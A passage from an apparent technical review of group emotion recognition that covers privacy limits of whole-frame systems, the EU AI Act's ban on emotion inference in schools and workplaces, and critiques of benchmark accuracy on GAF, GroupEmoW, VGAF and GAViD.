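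The network learned to draw from examples made by two existing programs that locate people's joints and facial landmarks. These programs marked as many as 104 faces in a single GAF 3.0 picture.

Augusma and colleagues tried two ways of drawing people. One has a fixed number of slots, each predicting the limbs of one person, so it handles only up to a preset number of people. The other maps where limbs and facial lines are likely to be without assigning them to anyone, so it works for any number of people. The two were about equally accurate.

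The next table gives validation accuracy, using the better drawing method in each case.

| Use of the outlines | GAF 3.0 (pictures) | VGAF (video without sound) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 76.6% |
| Only as an extra task during training | 83.0% | 77.3% |
| Also given to the part that predicts emotion | 90.1% | 79.8% |

Training the network to draw people as an extra task made almost no difference. Letting it use the drawings to predict emotion raised accuracy by 6.5 points on pictures and about three on video. Adding sound to the video system brought its accuracy to 82.3%, which is two more clips correct than the best earlier result Augusma and colleagues list.

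The gain on GAF 3.0 is large, but the team chose the best of many settings using the same images on which they reported the result. With the slot method, scores across the 14 settings ranged from 84.2% to 90.1%. Even the worst setting beat the version without outlines, so some of the improvement is probably real.

Augusma and colleagues conclude that group emotion depends on relations between people, which the network loses when it compresses the face outlines. Compression lowered accuracy on GAF 3.0 from 89.6% to 82.6%, but raised it from 55.3% to 75.0% on SAMSEMO, a collection of videos labelled for one person's emotion. The SAMSEMO system scored 72.3% with no outlines, so adding uncompressed outlines had lowered its accuracy by 17 points. The contrast between the two datasets may partly reflect how well each network handled a long list of extra inputs.

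The outlines of individual bodies and faces are bottom-up cues, and the whole-frame approach improved most on pictures when the network could use their positions and shapes.

Outlining people creates a trade-off between accuracy and privacy. If the system draws outlines only as a training task, its designers can delete the drawing part before anyone uses it, but then the outlines barely improve accuracy. The accurate version has to outline the people in every frame it analyses.

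### What the privacy claim covers

Augusma's thesis defines privacy preservation as leaving out information about individuals that could enable control, monitoring or surveillance. In practice, the designers give the system no cropped faces, skeletons or tracks of people's movements. The frames and soundtrack still contain recognisable faces and voices, so anyone who can copy the video can run an ordinary face reader on it.

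Augusma and colleagues say in their paper on VE-MD that it offers neither formal anonymisation nor cryptographic guarantees. Augusma also warns that some risk remains when few people are present, because a distinctive shape or position could identify someone. The thesis leaves as future work a network that keeps the relations between people without drawing them.

Other methods protect the input. The thesis describes a system by Zitouni and colleagues that covers people's faces and reads emotion from upper-body movements and the background. In recordings of conversations, it did about as well as with the faces visible. A system by Pentyala and colleagues classifies encrypted video, so the company running the software never sees the pictures. It can't yet keep up with a live camera because it takes about nine seconds to process a clip of three to five seconds.

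Information about individual members may also survive inside the network. VE-MD can turn its internal representation into outlines of bodies and faces, so that representation must contain people's positions and postures. An attacker could try to recover each person's expression or identity by training a second network on the same representation. A privacy claim would be much stronger if it included the success rate of such an attack.

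### Does a group score protect three people?

Even a perfectly secured system can reveal individual emotions through its published output if the group is small. Suppose software reports the exact average valence of three people, each scored −1, 0 or +1. An average of +1 means all three are pleased, −1 means all three are unhappy, and 0.67 means two are pleased and one is neutral. If two of them share their scores with each other, they can always work out the third person's.

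Real scores are less exact but still informative. In the three-person conversations studied by Iwata and colleagues, average group valence rose with each additional person laughing, so an accurate system's score would help narrow down how many were laughing. It would not always determine the number, because group valence at any single moment varies around the average.

Larger groups hide individuals better, but changes in membership can expose them. If ten people average 0.40, their scores add up to 4. If one leaves and the other nine then average 0.56, the remaining scores add up to about 5, so the person who left was at about −1. This works only if the system behaves like an average and nobody else's emotion changes. A unanimous result also reveals everyone's state in a group of any size, as when a class is labelled "all bored".

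A system could withhold scores for groups below a minimum size, say ten people, and add a little random error to each score it reports. The minimum would protect people in small meetings, and the random error would make it harder to work out what changed when someone left. Both measures would make the system less useful for small groups, which make up most of these datasets.

### What European law covers

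The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The Act defines biometric data as personal data, such as facial images, produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The data need not identify the person, so a system can meet the definition without recognising anyone. An index built from the wording of posts falls outside the definition because text is not biometric data.

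Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer a person's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, the Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. Those duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

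The ban is a serious problem for the classroom use that Petrova's team had in mind. Augusma's thesis mentions that such educational systems were expected to count as high-risk, but the final Act prohibits inferring students' emotions.

A developer could argue that a whole-frame system escapes the ban because it infers the emotion of a class, while the Act refers to the emotions of "a natural person". That argument is easiest to make for a system that measures only the noise in a hall of 300 people, and much harder for a seminar of four or for software that draws each student's face and body to reach its answer. If the system labels a class "negative" because every face looks miserable, it has in effect inferred how each student feels.

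The safety exception is narrow, and neither a tool for improving teaching nor one that lets a manager track the mood of a team meeting would normally qualify. Of the uses Huang and colleagues propose for the field, spotting danger in surveillance video of a public place would usually be high-risk but legal under the Act, whereas following students' emotions during collaborative learning would fall under the ban.

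## How accurate the systems are and what the scores hide

The newest group emotion recognition systems match the annotators' label on 80% to 95% of pictures, but most of these scores come from pictures the researchers could also use to tune their systems.

### The record so far

The survey by Huang and colleagues lists the published entries to the yearly EmotiW contests. The table shows the best contest scores alongside the best results from 2025 and 2026.

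| Dataset | Best contest score, on test data | Best score in 2025–2026 | System | Latest score measured on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAF 2.0 | 80.9% (2017) | 80.3% | *Incorporating Scene Context and Semantic Labels for Enhanced Group-level Emotion Recognition* | Validation |
| GAF 3.0 | 68.1% (2018) | 90.1% | Augusma and colleagues | Validation |
| GroupEmoW | – | 94.8% | BridgeFormer | Test |
| VGAF | 76.9% (2020) | 82.3%, with sound | Augusma and colleagues | Validation |

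Progress is clearest on the GroupEmoW dataset. The graph network by Guo and colleagues classified about 89% of the 1,589 test pictures correctly. The best systems of 2022 and 2023 scored about 90%, and BridgeFormer, from 2026, scored about 95%.

On GAF 2.0, no later system in these papers has matched the winner of the 2017 contest, which scored 83.7% on the validation pictures. The 2025 paper in the table counts 80.4% as the best earlier result because its comparison leaves out the contest winner.

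Augusma's team reported 90.1% accuracy on GAF 3.0 four months before Khan and colleagues described their own 84.1% as the highest reported. An entry to the 2018 contest had also reached 86.7% on the same validation pictures.

### Validation scores and test scores

That 2018 entry, which combined faces, bodies and the scene, scored 67.5% on the test pictures. The survey gives both scores for most entries:

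| Contest entry | Validation | Test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAF 2.0, winner | 83.7% | 80.9% | −2.8 |
| GAF 2.0, another entry | 65.0% | 75.1% | +10.1 |
| GAF 3.0, best on test | 79.0% | 68.1% | −10.9 |
| GAF 3.0, best on validation | 86.7% | 67.5% | −19.2 |
| GAF 3.0, third entry | 81.0% | 64.8% | −16.2 |
| GAF 3.0, fourth entry | 78.4% | 65.6% | −12.8 |
| VGAF 2020, winner | 74.3% | 76.9% | +2.6 |
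| VGAF 2023, winner | 78.7% | 75.1% | −3.6 |

Luck from tuning can't explain a drop of 11 points, let alone 19. Researchers try many versions of a system and keep the one that does best on the validation pictures, so its score is partly luck. But this effect is small on a large set. If a hundred versions all had a true accuracy of 80%, the luckiest would score only about 1.5 points too high on GAF 3.0's 4,346 validation pictures.

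All four GAF 3.0 entries scored more than ten points lower on the test pictures than on the validation pictures, so the test pictures were probably harder or labelled differently. The entry that scored 86.7% on validation must also have fitted the validation pictures in some way that didn't carry over, since it led the eventual best entry by almost eight points on validation and lost that lead on the test.

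Nobody outside the contests can check whether newer systems do better, because the organisers gave the GAF test labels only to participants and VGAF's test labels are not public either. Later researchers therefore train on the training set and report the validation score. If the 90.1% system lost as much as the 2018 entries did, it would score between 71% and 79% on the test pictures. That range is a guess based on four old systems, and a network that starts from far more general training may well lose less.

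Researchers usually choose the weights for combining predictions from faces, objects and scene on the validation set, then keep them fixed for the test set. Zhu and colleagues had no test labels, so doing so would have meant tuning and scoring on the same pictures. They instead compute the weights from each picture's own predictions. A more general fix would be to set aside part of GAF 3.0's 9,815 training pictures for tuning and use the validation set once, at the end.

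One weakness of GroupEmoW is that its test labels are public, so anyone can score a system on the test pictures as often as they like.

### GAViD's experiments, step by step

GAViD, the collection of five-second YouTube clips, has a separate test set of 1,046 clips. The recognition system that Kumar and colleagues built for it, CAGNet, works as follows:

1. It takes ten evenly spaced frames, the sound and a written description of the clip. Three existing networks turn these into sequences of 768-number lists, and training leaves those networks unchanged.
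2. It compares the inputs in pairs (picture and sound, picture and text, sound and text). Each moment in one input collects a weighted average of the other input, with more weight on the parts that match it.
3. It joins the results and multiplies each number by a learned weight between 0 and 1. This gate can, for example, turn up the sound when faces are hidden.
4. A small network turns the gated numbers into probabilities for positive, neutral and negative.

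During training, the software blanks out one input at random for each clip so that the system learns to work when one is missing. Kumar and colleagues report only modest drops in performance when they blanked out an input during testing, but they give no figures.

The paper describes the last step inconsistently. In one place it says that the system averages the probabilities from the three pairs. But for the clip of a boss scolding an employee, the pairs give "negative" probabilities of 0.81, 0.64 and 0.74, which average 0.73, while the final probability is 0.95. The gated network in steps 3 and 4 must therefore do something other than average them.

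| System | Inputs | Validation | Test | Test, after also training on validation clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "positive" | None | – | about 51% | about 51% |
| Video-GPT | Picture, sound | 52.0% | 51.9% | – |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Picture, sound | 54.1% | 54.8% | – |
| Inputs joined without a gate | All three | 62.6% | 58.6% | 61.6% |
| Picture and sound first, then text | All three | 62.0% | 57.5% | 60.1% |
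| CAGNet | Sound, text | 61.1% | 58.3% | 59.1% |
| CAGNet | Picture, text | 62.4% | 59.1% | 60.1% |
| CAGNet | Picture, sound | 63.4% | 59.5% | 60.9% |
| CAGNet | All three | 64.8% | 63.2% | 66.2% |

The full system beats always answering "positive" by about 12 points, and the version without text beats it by about 8.

Adding the descriptions to picture and sound raised accuracy by 1.4 points on the validation clips, 3.7 on the test clips and 5.3 after the extra training. Even with the descriptions, the simpler systems did worse on the test than CAGNet did with only picture and sound.

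The 1,046 test clips make the scores look more certain than they are. GAViD has about 16 clips per source video, so the test clips probably come from fewer than 70 videos. If the system tends to get clips from the same video right or wrong together, the test set may provide only as much information as a few hundred independent clips, and a gain of 3.7 points could be partly luck.

Video-ChatGPT produced the descriptions from the same clips, so they are not new evidence about the event. The version that uses only sound and text therefore still depends indirectly on the picture. GAViD's annotators checked the descriptions first, which nobody would do in ordinary use, so 63.2% is not the accuracy of a fully automatic system.

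Extra training data helped about as much as the descriptions did. Adding the 542 validation clips to the 3,503 training clips raised the full system's test score by three points, which suggests that the system had too few training examples.

CAGNet reached 61.3% accuracy on GAViD's five discrete emotions, while always answering "happy" would reach about 48%. Its F1 was only 0.46, compared with 0.61 for the three-class label. Rare emotions probably account for much of the difference. If fearful clips are as common in the test set as in the full dataset, the test set contains about a dozen, and a system could miss them all and lose only about one percentage point of accuracy.

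### General models without special training

The low scores of Video-GPT and LLaVA-NeXT are weak evidence of what general multimodal models can do now. LLaVA-NeXT dates from April 2024. For Video-GPT, Kumar and colleagues cite a model designed to generate the next clip of a video. It is unclear whether they trained either model on GAViD before testing it. LLaVA-NeXT had the higher accuracy but a much lower F1 (0.39 against 0.53), as would be expected if it answered "positive" most of the time.

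More recently, Khan and colleagues tested Gemini 3.0 Flash, the model that marked up their training pictures, by having it classify pictures directly with no training on the task. In the table, the combined figures for positive and negative groups are calculated from the class sizes.

| | GroupEmoW | GAF 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.0 Flash, no special training** | 84.7% | 75.0% |
| Neutral groups | 64.0% | 41.6% |
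| Positive and negative groups | 94% | 90% |
| **Specialised system from 2025** | 91.2% | 81.4% |
| Neutral groups | 86.0% | 68.4% |
| Positive and negative groups | 94% | 87% |

Gemini matched or beat the specialised system on groups that annotators labelled positive or negative. It scored lower overall only because it assigned an emotion to some groups that the annotators labelled neutral.

This slightly overstates Gemini's ability, since any model that rarely answers "neutral" will get more of the other two classes right. Still, the result seems to reflect a different boundary for "neutral" more than an inability to read groups. The specialised system learned the annotators' boundary from thousands of examples. A few labelled examples in the instructions might have taught it to Gemini, but Khan and colleagues report no such test. Gemini 3.0 Flash is also a single, fast model, so its scores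 are better read as a minimum for what general models can do.

The prompt and the method of reading a model's answers can affect its score as much as the model itself. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) re-examines a benchmark of emotion in single faces, which had concluded that such models hardly improved on random guessing. The benchmark's standard prompt required exactly 25 emotions for every face. A model that detected three had to add 22 more, and each of these was scored against an expert rating of zero. A different way of reading out the answers raised models' scores from below the level of agreement among experts to above it.

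A similar problem may explain a result in *Gems*. A video-language model got 1.17% of the nine-class group emotions right, when guessing would get about 11%. Its CCC for valence and arousal was 0, as it would be if the model gave nearly the same answer for every clip. But its squared error was lower than the trained GEMS model's, at 0.0105 against 0.0174 for valence and 0.0075 against 0.0104 for arousal. When clips differ little from one another, a model that always gives the same answer can still have a low squared error.

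Those arousal figures also raise doubts about the trained model. If a useless answer has an error of only 0.0075, arousal varies very little among the clips, and GEMS's CCC of 0.76 would require a correlation slightly above 1, which is impossible. Either one of the figures is wrong or they come from different clips.

Adding a language model to a specialised system doesn't always improve it. Iwata and colleagues also gave their transformer's inputs to Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model that they adapted to the task. Its CCC was lower than the transformer's, at 0.75 against 0.81 for arousal and 0.82 against 0.83 for valence. They caution that this doesn't show a general limit of language models, because they had little training data and tried only one way of feeding in the features.

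### The highest score that means anything

Judging by the published kappa, two people labelling the same GAViD clip agree about 83% of the time. How this affects the best possible score depends on why they disagree.

If every clip has a right answer and annotators make only occasional mistakes, each would have to be wrong about 9% of the time to produce 83% agreement. Another careful person would then match the majority vote on about 90% of clips, and a perfect system would match it on nearly all.

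Now suppose that annotators are equally likely to choose either of two labels on about a third of the clips, and that everyone agrees on the rest. Agreement is also 83%, but the majority label on the ambiguous clips is random, so no person or system could expect to match more than about 83% of the labels.

The truth is presumably somewhere in between. Either way, GAViD's 63% is far below what another person would achieve.

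Scores of 94.8% on GroupEmoW and 90.1% on GAF 3.0 are much harder to interpret, because neither dataset has a published score for agreement between annotators. GroupEmoW also excludes pictures without a consensus, which raises the maximum possible score. A system that scores higher than an individual annotator might have learned the consensus better than any one person knows it, but it might also have learned habits shared by this particular set of annotators.

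*Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* uses a better standard. Four experts rated each image in its benchmark, and each model is tested on whether it agrees with one expert as well as a second expert does. The comparison focuses on the five of 40 emotions on which the experts agreed most, chosen before any model was scored. Group emotion researchers could make the same comparison if they published the individual votes.

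*Gems* includes a small human comparison in which ten people labelled ten clips. Their agreement was 69% on the type of situation and 67% on the situational emotion. The trained model identified 15.5% of situations correctly, so vague categories don't explain its low accuracy.

### One number for three classes

Systems with similar overall accuracy can differ widely on individual classes. *Incorporating Scene Context and Semantic Labels for Enhanced Group-level Emotion Recognition* compares several versions of its system on GAF 2.0. Two of them score 77.8% and 78.8% overall, but one gets 64.6% of the neutral groups right and the other 79.8%. The version that does worse on neutral groups does better on negative ones, with 85.3% right against 76.6%, so someone who wants to find unhappy groups might prefer it.

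The three classes also leave out energy. Zhu and colleagues tested their system on MultiEmoVA with five classes that combine valence and arousal, such as "high negative" and "medium positive", after leaving out a sixth class with only ten pictures. Average recall was 61.2%, compared with 79.5% on the three classes of GAF 2.0. Part of the drop comes from MultiEmoVA having so few training pictures. But the system also tended to label "medium negative" groups as "medium positive", so mild unhappiness seems to be hard to tell from mild pleasure.

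Numerical scales have a similar problem. Iwata's model had a high CCC of 0.81 for arousal, but its mean absolute error was 0.111, compared with 0.163 for always predicting the average. A constant answer was already close because the conversations were calm nearly all the time. The CCC shows that the model follows the rises and falls in arousal, but these were rare.

### Moving to other data

The most direct test of whether a system has learned more than one dataset's conventions is to train it on one dataset and test it on another. Khan and colleagues did this with their picture system:

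| Trained on | Tested on GroupEmoW | Tested on GAF 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GroupEmoW | 92.4% | 79.5% |
| GAF 3.0 | 88.2% | 84.1% |

Changing the training data lowered scores by a little over four points in each direction. That is a good result, but the drop is as large as the gap between the best GroupEmoW systems of 2023 and 2026. Much of the difference between one year's best system and another's could therefore come from a closer fit to one team's labelling habits.

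The system trained on GAF 3.0 scored higher on GroupEmoW, which it was not trained on, than on GAF 3.0 itself. GroupEmoW is the easier dataset, so the gap between 94.8% on GroupEmoW and 84.1% on GAF 3.0 reflects differences between the images more than differences between the systems.

Khan and colleagues conclude that their system used the regions marked by Gemini to learn patterns that hold across datasets. They don't report the same test for the version without marked regions, so the network's general training may explain the result instead. The test is also easy because both datasets consist of web photographs found by searching for many of the same events, and some pictures could be in both.

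Almost nobody has tested how systems handle harder changes of setting, such as from small groups to crowds, and none of these papers reports accuracy by country or culture. Iwata and colleagues warn that their model may have a cultural bias because their participants talked in Japanese. GroupEmoW would be convenient for checking cultural bias, because its pictures came from the Chinese search engine Baidu as well as from Google, Bing and Flickr. If there is a record of each picture's source, anyone with a trained system could quickly compare its scores across sources.
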